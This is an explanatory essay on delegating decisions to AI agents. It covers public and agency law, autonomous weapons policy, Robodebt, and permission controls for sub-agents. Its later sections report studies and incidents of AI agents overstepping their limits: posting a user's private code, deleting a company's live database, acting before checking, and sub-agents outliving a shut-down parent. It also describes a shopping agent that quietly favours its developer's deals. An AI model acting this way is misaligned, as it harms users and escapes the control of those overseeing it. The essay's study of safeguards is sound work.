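The Australian government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a royal commission. That is an average of about A$4,000 per person. The New Daily's (2023) coverage of the commission's report put the money wrongfully recovered at more than A$750 million, from 381,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the scheme was also linked to several suicides.

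Public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept using averaged income as the sole basis for debts until November 2019, according to the summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts it had raised wholly or partly through averaging.

Robodebt shows how much harm automated demands for money can do, but it is weaker evidence for a rule that a person must approve each one. The arithmetic worked as designed, so an official who repeated the calculation would have confirmed the debt. Only an official who asked for payslips would have found the mistake. A ban on automating discretionary decisions would not have covered the scheme either, because dividing a yearly income by 26 involves no discretion. Germany's separate requirement of a legal basis would have been more useful, since Australia's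 Federal Court found the scheme unlawful.

Finland allows automated systems to refuse claims as well as grant them. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* explains that a person who receives a negative decision from a system can apply for an administrative review. That protects people who know how to object, but it does little for those who assume the computer must be right. Finnish Customs does not automate sanctions, but it has started using automated decision-making in processing requests for review. If a machine both refused a claim and rejected the request for review, the applicant might never reach a person.

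Another weakness of the boundary is that approvals can also harm people. A permit for a noisy factory helps its owner but harms the neighbours. When a fund has a fixed budget, each wrong grant leaves less for later applicants. If the invented housing office let its agent approve claims freely but made refusals burdensome, managers under pressure might tune it to approve doubtful claims. The fund could then run out by autumn, leaving nothing for families whose roofs leak in winter.

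The rule would still be simple to apply. Each week, the agent would handle the 1,700 payments and people would decide the 300 refusals and recoveries. But each officer has time for only 30 files a week, so the office would need ten officers to give each of those 300 cases a real human decision.

### The use of lethal force

American policy does not ban delegating the decision to kill, though many people support such a ban. The governing directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target.

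Pentagon policy distinguishes three levels of autonomy, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can select and attack targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. Directive 3000.09 generally allows autonomous weapons if three senior officials approve them before formal development and three approve them again before the military fields them. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions or intended targets requires a new review.

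One exemption from senior review covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that arrive very fast or in overwhelming numbers. It applies only to "materiel targets", meaning equipment such as incoming missiles. The exemption makes sense on competence grounds, because a person may be too slow to approve each interception. A system intended to select and attack people would still need the senior approvals, however fast it had to respond.

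The word "appropriate" is open to wide interpretation. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for repeating the phrase from its 2012 policy without clarifying it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a draft defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would add detail by requiring that human operators be able to supervise and stop weapons, and that weapons keep records of how they selected targets. The draft also urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its only categorical ban is on AI deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and the ban does not cover choosing nuclear targets.

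In November 2026 the American and Chinese presidents discussed human involvement in military AI decisions in Shenzhen. The fullest account comes from the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said the two presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using "SI" (super intelligence) as the Trump administration's term for AI. He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later said that no major operation should begin without a human being involved.

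The first of these formulations covers every military decision that uses AI, while the others cover only major actions, which could leave out a single drone strike. "Involved" could also mean anything from choosing the target to switching on the system. Bessent defined neither "involved" nor "major" in the remarks that AsiaOne quotes. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work.

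Xi's reported position was broader and did not set a rule about weapons. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes him as urging the two countries to deal with AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation of AI. The November statements are therefore evidence of a shared political position, but not yet a rule that anyone could check a weapon against.

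Accuracy is a poor basis for a permanent ban on autonomous weapons, because people also kill by mistake. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on service in an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan to argue for human judgement, but the title describes a failure of human judgement. If a weapon could distinguish fighters from civilians more reliably than frightened soldiers, a ban based on accuracy would lead to more civilian deaths.

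The legitimacy argument is strongest for lethal force. Nobody can compensate a dead person or hear their appeal, so a later review cannot correct the decision. Many people also think it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide that someone should die. Others reply that a person would rather survive because a machine was accurate than be killed by a soldier who can be held accountable. Better test results will not settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

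The seriousness of a decision also matters in civilian government. Canada, for example, requires a human to make the final decision at its higher impact levels. But seriousness is harder to judge in advance when it depends on the person affected. Refusing a repair could inconvenience a healthy couple but endanger an elderly man with lung disease. An office that required human decisions only for serious refusals would need to know which applicants were vulnerable before it assigned their claims to a person or an AI agent.

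### How trust law gave up its ban

The strongest counterexample to permanent bans comes from trust law. A trustee manages property for someone else's benefit, such as money a parent has left for a child. American law traditionally let trustees delegate ministerial acts but not discretionary ones, and it treated choosing investments as discretionary. A trustee who knew little about shares could take advice but had to decide personally.

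The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, a model statute that most American states have since adopted, replaced the ban on delegation by trustees with a set of duties. Section 9 lets a trustee delegate investment and management functions if a prudent trustee with comparable skills could properly do so. The trustee must take reasonable care in choosing the agent, setting the scope and terms of the delegation, and periodically reviewing the agent's actions. A trustee who meets these duties is not liable for the agent's decisions. The agent owes the trust a duty to take reasonable care to comply with the terms, and accepts the jurisdiction of the state's courts.

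The change shows that discretion alone is a weak reason for a permanent ban, since investment decisions were as discretionary after 1994 as before. But several conditions made the exchange workable, and not all of them hold for AI agents.

The ban on delegation had begun to harm the beneficiaries it was supposed to protect, because professional managers had skills that many trustees lacked. For some tasks, an AI agent may already have skills that the people responsible lack, and an organisation can test whether it does.

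Trustees could also review the results. An investment manager produces regular accounts, and a trustee can compare the returns with those of a similar portfolio. This comparison gives the trustee some evidence, though luck can hide bad judgement for years. The housing office can similarly check a payment by sending an inspector to see the repair. A wrongly refused claim leaves no repair to inspect, so the office would have to reopen refused claims to learn how often its agent had wrongly refused one.

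Money could usually make up for a bad investment, and Section 9 could release a careful trustee from liability because the trust could sue the manager instead. An AI agent has no money and owes no legal duties. If the law released the housing office in the same way, an applicant might have nobody to hold responsible unless a company had agreed to be liable for what the agent did.

Section 9 authorises a trustee to delegate investing and managing the property, but not deciding how much each child receives. A parent may have chosen a particular trustee to make that decision because the trustee knew the family. The drafters removed a ban that rested largely on concerns about competence, but did not extend the permission to a decision that people have reason to keep with the trustee on grounds of legitimacy.

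An organisation can use the same distinction when it writes down what its agent may not do. If the reason for a ban is competence, the rule should specify what evidence would lift it, such as an error rate below that of trained officers on reopened claims. Otherwise the ban may last long after it has stopped protecting anyone. If the reason is legitimacy, the rule should name the person who decides and specify what that person must be free to change. The invented housing office might reserve for named people the power to define "urgent", including any exceptions, and the final decision when an applicant contests a refusal or a demand for repayment. It could then delegate the remaining decisions, including uncontested refusals, but only under controls that can find the mistakes applicants never report.

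## Deciding who or what may receive the power

After an organisation settles which decisions it can delegate, it must choose who or what will make them. Public law distinguishes mainly between people inside the institution and everyone outside it. An AI agent is hard to place in either group because an office may write the agent's instructions and run it on the office's files, while a private company trains and updates the underlying model.

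### Subordinates and outsiders

The leading American ruling is the D.C. Circuit's *US Telecom Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* (2004), usually known as *U.S. Telecom*. Congress had instructed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts of their local networks established telephone companies must rent to new competitors. The FCC had to consider whether lacking a part would "impair" a competitor. For the switches serving homes and small businesses, it found impairment nationwide but let state regulators decide otherwise for their own markets, which they had almost unlimited discretion to define. A company that disliked the result could ask the FCC for a ruling, but the FCC did not promise to respond.

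The court struck this arrangement down. It held that an agency may subdelegate to its own subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise, but to outsiders only if there is evidence that Congress allowed it. The court treated the state regulators as outsiders even though they were public bodies that already regulated telephone companies.

Judge Stephen Williams, who wrote the opinion, gave two reasons. An agency clearly remains responsible for what its subordinates decide, but when it gives power to outsiders, "lines of accountability may blur". Outsiders may also pursue goals that differ from those of the agency and the statute.

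An agency can still use outsiders to gather facts or give advice. It can also make an outsider's consent a condition of its own approval if the two decisions are reasonably connected. For example, the managers of a federal seashore could require drivers to hold a permit from the neighbouring town. But an agency may not "rubber-stamp" an outsider's decision while claiming to have only taken advice.

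Stephenson, in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, notes that the opinion gives no weight to expertise. The FCC had defended its plan mainly by arguing that state regulators knew their local markets better. The court did not deny this, but thought it mattered more that the FCC take responsibility for a decision Congress had given it. Stephenson, who was Williams's clerk at the time, suggests that the FCC might lawfully have asked the states for recommendations and accepted nearly all of them. The agency would then have made an explicit decision each time, which a company could challenge.

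This is a version of the legitimacy argument. If expertise could not justify giving the decision to state regulators, an AI agent's low error rate would not by itself justify giving it a similar decision. Stephenson accepts that the rule may make decisions less accurate and give agencies more work, but thinks this may be worth it to stop them from outsourcing hard choices.

He also doubts that the boundary between deciding and advising is as clear as the court suggested. In an earlier case, *Tabor*, the same court had let a federal board certify pension actuaries who had passed a private society's exam, although the board neither designed the exam nor directly reviewed it. Williams explained this as a legitimate use of outside input, but it could equally be described as letting the society decide who qualified. An AI agent that scores a grant claim against fixed criteria raises the same difficulty,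 since the score might be a fact for the decision-maker to consider or, in practice, the decision itself.

### The *Carltona* principle

Under the *Carltona* principle in British law, an official's decision is legally the minister's own. The principle comes from *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), in which the Court of Appeal upheld a civil servant's use of a minister's wartime power to requisition property. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers had too many functions to perform them all personally, and that they answered to Parliament for what their officials did.

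The Australian Government Solicitor's *Delegations, authorisations and the Carltona principle* (2022) contrasts this with formal delegation under an Australian statute. A formal delegate acts in their own name and must use their own discretion. The person who delegated the power can issue guidelines, but cannot direct the delegate's decision unless the statute allows it. This would be a poor arrangement for an AI agent, because the office would give up the right to instruct it. An official acting under *Carltona* does not have this independence, so *Carltona* is the closer model for an office that wants to keep control.

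Some powers are too serious for the *Carltona* principle to apply. The Australian Government Solicitor describes *Ozmanian*, in which a man asked the immigration minister for a visa that only the minister could grant. An official decided that the request did not need the minister's attention, and the minister's adviser signed a refusal that the minister never saw. The judge held that the principle did not let anyone else decide whether the minister should consider the request. A higher court later reversed the ruling on other grounds. The reasoning is relevant to an AI agent that decides which claims an officer should see, because that decision may settle the outcome.

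British judges have also suggested that an official's seniority should match the gravity of the power. In *Oladehinde*, a deportation case, Lord Griffiths required "a person of suitable seniority", and accepted two immigration inspectors with 22 and 24 years of experience. A court made this a more general rule in 2007. In *Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a minister should have personally considered whether to detain Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, without trial.

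Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, argues that these protections are weaker than they look. Once a court accepts that a minister can delegate a power, it asks only whether the choice of official was irrational. Even in *Adams*, the judges relied mainly on the wording of the statute and treated the gravity of detention as a supporting reason. They also did not overturn a 1960s ruling that the Home Secretary need not personally approve the type of breathalyser that police used. That ruling is a worrying precedent for AI because a fault in an approved model can affect every applicant, just as a fault in an approved breathalyser can affect every driver tested.

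Butler's main complaint is that courts look for the person who made the final decision. If an official signs the decision, the delegation is usually lawful, even if a software developer made the choices that shaped the result. Courts also tend to assume that a minister can delegate either all of a power or none of it. Since no minister could personally decide thousands of cases, courts usually conclude that the minister can delegate the whole power.

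An exception is *Noon v Matthews* (2014), about the body that manages the River Cam in Cambridge. The High Court held that its members had to set the policy on prosecuting unlawful punt operators themselves, but could let their river manager decide whether to prosecute in each case. It rejected the alternative of having the manager prepare prosecutions for the members to approve one by one.

Butler thinks a similar division could work for algorithms. A senior official cannot review every decision, but can make the few design choices that affect all of them. In the invented housing office, one such choice is how many wrong refusals to tolerate to prevent one wrong payment. If nobody in the office decides this, the supplier's default settings will apply. Butler doubts that judges will develop the law this far on their own, and admits that there is no sharp boundary between policy and operations.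 But an organisation can reserve these choices for a senior official now, without waiting for the courts.

### An AI agent as a tool

The simplest view of an AI system, given in a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2017), is that "machine learning is just like any other machine" when responsible officials use it properly. The *Restatement*'s comment on software agrees. On this view, the housing office remains responsible for a wrong refusal because it has delegated nothing.

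In *Around the Black Box* (*LSE Law Review*, 2021), Casale disputes Coglianese and Lehr's argument that an algorithm has no self-interest, that officials control what it tries to achieve, and that it resembles measuring instruments agencies already use. Casale replies that a machine-learning system can base its outputs on patterns that nobody told it to use. For example, officials at the housing office might ask their agent to find urgent repairs without knowing that it gives more weight to well-written letters, in which case they would have chosen its goal but not how it pursued that goal.

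Calling the agent a tool causes another problem when no person considers the case. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax official entered information into a system that generated a letter, but did not read the letter before it went out. In it, the tax office appeared to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 in full settlement. Pintarich paid, but the tax office later demanded interest that he thought it had waived.

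Two of the three appeal judges sided with the tax office. They held that it had never decided to waive the interest, because the official had not gone through the mental process of reaching that conclusion. As Casale summarises the test, a decision requires both a mental element and an outward expression. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change now that computers could produce decisions without human thought, and that officials should not be able to disown what they had presented to the public as a decision.

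The majority's approach protects public money from software errors, but the person who relied on the letter bears the cost. Suppose the housing agent sends a family an award letter, and the family hires a builder. If no officer had considered the claim, the office might argue that it had never awarded anything. Kerr's approach is fairer here. Like apparent authority, it starts from what the office led the family to believe. The majority might have treated the case differently if the tax office had deliberately set up a system to make such decisions, but in *Pintarich* the official had meant to send a different message.

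A legislature can remove the uncertainty. Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions, and treats those decisions as the minister's own. Casale says Britain has no equivalent of the *Pintarich* test. But Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warns in his lecture *AI and Public Law* that British judges will still have to determine whether an automated output counts as a "decision" under each statute.

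### An AI agent as a subordinate or an outsider

Casale proposes that courts treat the use of a machine-learning system like the use of an official under *Carltona*. They would consider how serious the decision is, how capable the system is, and whether the responsible official keeps enough oversight. This would let a judge rule on whether the office should have given the system the decision, without working out how an opaque model reached its answer. An office could then automate minor decisions but not, for instance, predictions of who will reoffend.

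This is a sensible guide for an office choosing what to automate, but existing law gives it limited support. Butler shows that courts have rarely given seriousness much weight. It is also unclear whether they would count many small harms as one serious harm, which matters for an agent that makes 1,600 small payments a week. Sales cautions against assuming that *Carltona* extends to automated systems, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person includes delegating to a machine. Bateman (2019), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, is similarly sceptical, because public law by default holds a human responsible for the use of statutory powers.

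Casale suggests that consistent output might stand in for a human official's years of experience. A record of correct decisions on similar claims would be better evidence that an agent is fit for the job, because a system can consistently make the same mistake, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did with its faulty averaging method.

If the agent is an outsider, the *U.S. Telecom* rule would require clear permission from the legislature before the agent could decide anything. Without that permission, the hypothetical housing office could use the agent to read builders' estimates and recommend outcomes, but officers would have to decide all 2,000 claims a week. That would take 67 officers, each deciding 30 claims a week.

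Limiting an outsider to fact-finding does not guarantee that officials make the decision. Butler recounts how the British Home Office asked ETS, a private exam company, to identify cheating in an English test that students took for their visas. ETS's voice-recognition software flagged 97 per cent of 58,000 results as fraudulent. Formally, ETS had only supplied facts, but the Home Office relied on its findings to withdraw thousands of visas.

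According to the legal scholar Marion Oswald, quoted in a University of Otago presentation, staff who unthinkingly follow an algorithm that their own organisation built may be illegally restricting their own discretion. If an outside company built or runs the algorithm, she writes, they may instead be illegally delegating the decision.

Who can change the software matters more than who built it. Suppose the housing office buys a model, tests it on old claims, and runs a fixed version that the supplier cannot alter. The supplier has influenced the agent's behaviour, but the office could examine the result before accepting it. If the supplier can update the model overnight, it can change how the agent decides claims without the office's agreement. The office should then treat the supplier as an outsider who shares in the decision, even if city employees wrote every instruction the agent receives.

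### Private suppliers and their interests

American courts are especially suspicious of delegation to private parties who have a stake in the result. The main precedent is *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). A 1935 statute let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of more than half the miners, set maximum working hours for the whole industry. Large producers could therefore impose terms on smaller competitors that had not agreed to them. The Supreme Court struck this down, contrasting private competitors with officials, who are "presumptively disinterested".

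Unlike the coal producers, a model supplier has no statutory power over anyone. Courts might also accept its role if a public body supervised it. But before buying a model, it is still useful to ask whether the person exercising the power gains from one outcome at somebody else's expense, which is the question behind *Carter Coal*.

In the invented housing office, the supplier would usually have no reason to care whether a particular family gets a grant. That would change if the contract paid the supplier a share of the money it recovered from households. A supplier that also sold repair loans would gain from refusals, since rejected applicants might need to borrow. Even a flat fee can create a milder conflict. Refusals cut the city's spending immediately, and a supplier hoping to renew its contract may want the agent to look cheap to run. The office should check for these conflicts again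 whenever the supplier updates the model or changes owners.

Private buyers face the same problem. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a shopping agent that picks a $450 item over a $425 one because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. The user pays $25 more and may never find out. According to Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2026), there is currently no requirement to disclose such interests and no standard way to do it.

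Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls developers "shadow principals" because they influence what an agent does while it is supposedly acting for its user. She argues that agency law is badly equipped to deal with this influence, which is persistent, extensive and hard to see, but incomplete because the user directs the agent too. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had earlier used the phrase more broadly, to include platforms and advertisers.

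Agency law has a rule for human delegates who serve two principals. An estate agent, for example, can usually act for both the buyer and the seller if both know and consent. The rule is hard to apply to a developer, which may have shaped the AI agent's behaviour during training, long before the user gave it a task. The user cannot give meaningful consent to an influence that nobody has described. Lee still wants to adapt agency law's existing tools to cover developers.

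A developer's influence over an agent does not always harm the people the agent deals with. A developer might train its model to refuse to forge documents, and that limit should hold even if a dishonest user objects. So influence alone does not show a conflict of interest. It is worrying when the developer gains from steering the agent and the user has no way to discover it.

A public office that buys from a private company must still answer to the applicant. *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* argues that private supply should not displace the public authority's accountability. The office therefore needs to know enough about the supplier's interests to defend its choice.

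### When an agent creates sub-agents

An AI agent may split a job into parts and start other agents to do them. Under section 3.15 of the *Restatement*, a human agent needs authority to appoint a subagent and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. An AI agent cannot bear that responsibility, so the people who let it create subagents must. They should therefore give it this power expressly or not at all. The Australian Government Solicitor describes a similar default for public officials, who may not pass on the power to delegate unless a statute says so.

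Engineers have proposed technical versions of these rules. In *DelegateGuard (2026)*, each grant of authority includes a number showing how many more times the holder may pass that authority on. The number must fall at each step, and an agent at zero cannot delegate. *AGENTCAP (2026)* adds a requirement that each step have an explicit rule on which types of agent may delegate to which others.

The other common rule is that a sub-agent may hold only permissions that its parent holds. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills (2026)* extends this to chains of any length. If each agent's permissions are a subset of its parent's, the last agent's permissions are also a subset of the first's. *The Agent Operating System (AOS) (2026)* applies the same idea to budgets and expiry dates. A sub-agent that needs permissions its parent lacks must get them from an independent authority.

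*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents (2026)* warns that agents often break this rule by passing on authority without narrowing it, so a sub-agent asked only to summarise a document might also be able to edit it. The paper describes narrowing as an intuition that a few early sources share, not yet a settled consensus. *Access Control for Agentic AI (2026)* cites a test on 5,400 generated chains in which checking each step took about 0.22 milliseconds, so speed is not a convincing reason to leave out the checks.

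The subset rule can still fail to limit an agent's authority if permissions come from more than one source. Suppose the housing office's claims agent creates a repairs agent, which creates a payments agent. The city's finance department also uses this payments agent to keep bank details up to date, and has given it separate permission to do so.

| Level | Agent | Permissions from the housing office | Permissions from the finance department |
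|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims agent | Read claims, refuse claims, pay the account on file | None |
| 2 | Repairs agent | Read claims, pay the account on file | None |
| 3 | Payments agent | Pay the account on file | Change the account on file |

The chain passes the test because each agent's housing permissions are a subset of its parent's. But the payments agent, which has the fewest housing permissions, is the most dangerous agent in the chain. It can change a family's bank details and then send the grant to the new account, so in effect it can pay anyone, which neither the claims agent nor the repairs agent can do.

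*Access Control for Agentic AI* proves that delegation cannot increase authority. The proof does not rule this out, because it covers only authority passed down the chain, and here the extra power came from outside the chain. *Agent-ZTA (2026)* notes earlier work on this kind of risk, in which individually permissible actions become harmful in combination.

The city could limit each permission to the task for which it was issued, so that the payments agent could not change bank details while handling a grant. That would stop the simplest version of the problem, but the agent could still change the details during a finance task and make the payment later, during a housing task. It would be safer to do what accounts departments do with people, and prevent anyone who can change bank details from also making payments. The city would then have to run two payments agents, and check the combined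 permissions of each before giving it new ones.

Budgets can grow in a similar way. Suppose the claims agent may spend up to $3.2 million a week on small payments, and gives each of three sub-agents the same limit. No sub-agent has a higher limit than its parent, but together they could spend $9.6 million a week. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires that the budgets of sub-agents running at the same time add up to no more than the parent has left.

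Information is harder to contain than permissions. *Subjects, Not Authors (2026)* proposes that the owner of data, as well as the agent holding it, should set a ceiling on what sub-agents may access. This resembles *Catlin v. Bell*, where the owner of the hats had a say in who could sell them. But the paper concedes that the ceiling cannot control what a sub-agent learns from its parent. For example, the housing office could block the payments agent from opening medical records, but the claims agent might still mention an applicant's lung disease in its instructions to the payments agent.

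Finally, a sub-agent should lose its authority when its parent does. In *AGENTCAP*, a sub-agent's permission is valid only if every grant above it is still valid when it is checked. This works only if the sub-agent has to check. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that sub-agents can keep running after someone shuts down their parent.

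*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends short-lived permissions and live checks for high-risk powers, because a disconnected sub-agent may not receive a revocation immediately. The housing office's payments agent makes 1,600 small payments in a 40-hour week, or 40 an hour. If the office revoked the claims agent's authority but the payments agent's permission lasted another six hours, the payments agent could make 240 more payments at that rate, worth up to $480,000. If permissions expired every five minutes, it could make only three or four.

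## Writing the mandate

After choosing an AI agent as its delegate, an organisation has to put more in the written mandate than it would for a human official, especially if the agent holds wide powers. The agent may lack the background knowledge that lets human officials work under short, vague mandates.

### A drafting standard from constitutional law

The intelligible-principle test for laws that delegate power also works as a checklist for drafting a mandate. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court (2025) said the test requires Congress to make clear "the general policy" the agency is to pursue and "the boundaries" of its authority. Congress must also provide standards that let courts and the public tell whether the agency has followed the law.

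A provision that failed the test in 1935 had none of this. It let the President ban the transport of petroleum products but gave no policy or criterion for whether, when or how to do so. An office that told its AI agent only that it "may suspend grants" would make the same mistake.

The telecommunications law that the Court upheld in 2025 gave much better guidance. Congress wanted the regulator to subsidise basic communications services, but expected technology to change which services counted as basic. So it told the regulator to consider whether a service is essential to education, public health or public safety, whether a substantial majority of residential customers subscribe to it, and whether carriers are deploying it in public networks. Critics who think a subsidised service is a luxury can check how many residential customers subscribe to it.

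Laws rarely fail this test in court, so anyone drafting a mandate should apply a stricter one, particularly about whether outsiders can check compliance. The drafter can find out by giving the mandate and a sample of decisions to two people who did not write it, and asking them which decisions broke the rules. An instruction to "fund urgent repairs" would probably fail, because the two readers could disagree about what "urgent" means.

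### Why a mandate needs both a purpose and a cap

A cap is useful only if it is reasonably close to what the task needs. The hypothetical $5 trillion limit in *Consumers' Research* would not have restrained the regulator, because the programme costs a tiny fraction of that amount.

The statute's better limit is the word "sufficient". The Supreme Court illustrated it with a friend asked to order sufficient food for five people. If 500 boxes of pizza arrived, the friend would not have followed instructions. But judging what is sufficient requires knowing what the money is for, so the Court also examined the law's guidance on which services to fund.

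A mandate that states a purpose but no number is riskier when the delegate is an AI agent, because an agent does not pause for review unless someone makes it. The regulator applies the word "sufficient" only four times a year. It announces each quarter's contribution rate in a public notice, has 14 days to revise it, and can correct for an excess in the next quarter.

Suppose the invented housing office's only instruction to its agent was to pay whatever was sufficient for urgent repairs, and after a model update the agent began to treat peeling paint as urgent. Over a weekend it could reopen 10,000 old claims and pay $1,000 on each, losing the office $10 million without any single payment looking alarming.

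Justice Gorsuch argued in dissent that Congress had to set something like a tax rate or a cap. Whether or not he was right about the Constitution, a cap is a sensible precaution for an agent that acts thousands of times before anyone checks its work. The cap limits the damage if the agent misunderstands its purpose, and the purpose still guides its decisions below the cap.

### How agency law fills the gaps

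No mandate can cover every situation. Under section 2.02 of the *Restatement*, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a delegate may do what the principal's instructions state or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The delegate must interpret both the instructions and the objectives reasonably. If the delegate knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning applies. Otherwise, the delegate must read the instruction as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context.

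A driver hired to take a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, even if nobody mentioned it. But in a 2018 case, a lawyer hired for tax and estate planning had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form. Lawyers ordinarily sign documents for clients, but agreeing to arbitrate disputes with a hospital has nothing to do with planning an estate.

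If a delegate is unsure which of two things the principal wants and can easily ask, it is hard to show that guessing was reasonable. Riedl and Desai compare this implied authority with value alignment in AI, because both involve a delegate with incomplete instructions. To fill gaps safely, an AI agent would have to interpret instructions much as a reasonable person would, and ask when that person would.

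### How AI agents interpret their instructions

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions and develops 286 test tasks from them. In one task, a user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult an online forum. During one run, the agent posted the user's sensitive code on the forum from the user's account, then reported the correct fix.

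The researchers ran every task with four models at two levels of reasoning effort, using three harnesses (the programs that run a model and connect it to tools). Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6 per cent for the worst. More reasoning barely changed the rate. Runs in which the agent completed the task were about as likely to include an unauthorised action, at 19.1 per cent.

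Most of this overreach happened without an attacker. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 23.5 per cent of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6 per cent when the task contained a malicious instruction. The housing office therefore could not solve the problem just by screening applicants' letters for hidden commands.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out access controls, so their figures show how agents behave without them. The tasks were short and the user was simulated. The count of unauthorised actions could also be too low, because it included only those the researchers had specified in advance.

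*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which gaps in an instruction cause the most trouble. The researchers worded each of 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code, in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction described the action and the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs, depending on the model and harness. Across all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing, the rate was 27.0 to 46.3 per cent.

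The clarity of the target mattered most. When the instruction named the exact target, 67.9 per cent of the runs in which agents acted were fully correct, compared with 8.6 per cent for the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one". Vagueness about the action reduced the figure less, from 50.9 to 29.4 per cent. Agents acted almost as often when the stakes were higher, in 64.0 per cent of runs when a mistake would affect a shared or live system and 65.5 per cent when it would be contained.

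Ji and colleagues mostly tested smaller models and switched off requests for confirmation, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the best current agents make mistakes. The comparison between wordings is more useful to someone drafting a mandate. An officer who wants to recover an overpayment from a family called Garcia should give the agent the claim number, because the city may have several families with that name.

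Asking the user seems to help agents stay within their authority. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. This does not prove that asking prevented the mistakes, since agents may ask more often when a limit is easy to see.

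A mandate should list the cases that the agent must refer to a person, and the office should give the agent an easy way to refer them. Telling an agent to ask when in doubt is not enough. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models prompted to seek clarification either did so on every query or asked questions too vague to help. That study covered only question answering, but Ji and colleagues found a related problem in agents that take actions, which asked more often when the target was unclear but not when the stakes were higher. One model also asked three times as often in one harness as in another, possibly because only one of the harnesses offered a specific tool for asking.

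The timing of the question matters too. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one but refuse or ask about the other. The best model handled both correctly in 59.5 per cent of pairs, while acting at random would succeed in at most 25 per cent. Some agents objected only after doing something irreversible, such as cancelling a flight before discovering that they could not book a suitable replacement. Models released since then may do better, but requiring an agent to complete its checks before it takes an irreversible step adds little burden.

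### Limits that a system can enforce

Written instructions are weak protection if the agent has the technical means to break them. Ji and colleagues recount that in 2026 an AI agent, reportedly working on a test system, deleted the live database and backups of the company PocketOS, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on the company. An agent with access only to the test system could not have done this, however badly it misread its instructions.

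In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu argue that automated systems without explicit controls act to the full extent of their capabilities, so the principal has to build the limits of their authority into the systems.

The usual tool is a credential, a digital proof of what its holder may access. The office can limit a credential to particular records and actions, make it expire at a set time, or make it read-only. A payment system can refuse payments above a cap. Bucci and Lu also recommend checking authority each time the agent acts, and refusing the action if the check fails or cannot run. In the housing office, this would delay some grants during a network failure, so officers would need a way to make emergency payments by hand.

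Credentials also leave out much of what the principal meant. A credential can allow the agent to pay grants of up to $2,000 without specifying what the grants are for, so it would not stop a payment for repainting a kitchen. To find such mistakes, an auditor needs a record of what the agent did, who authorised it and on what terms.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed way to produce such records, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. Each AI agent would be registered to a legally responsible person or organisation. A separate program would compare each of the agent's actions with coded rules, then allow it, deny it, refer it to the responsible person, or forward it to another control system. The program would record the agent's identity, the version of the rule it applied, the result and the time. It would also store a digital fingerprint of the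 data the agent sent or received, which would reveal any later changes.

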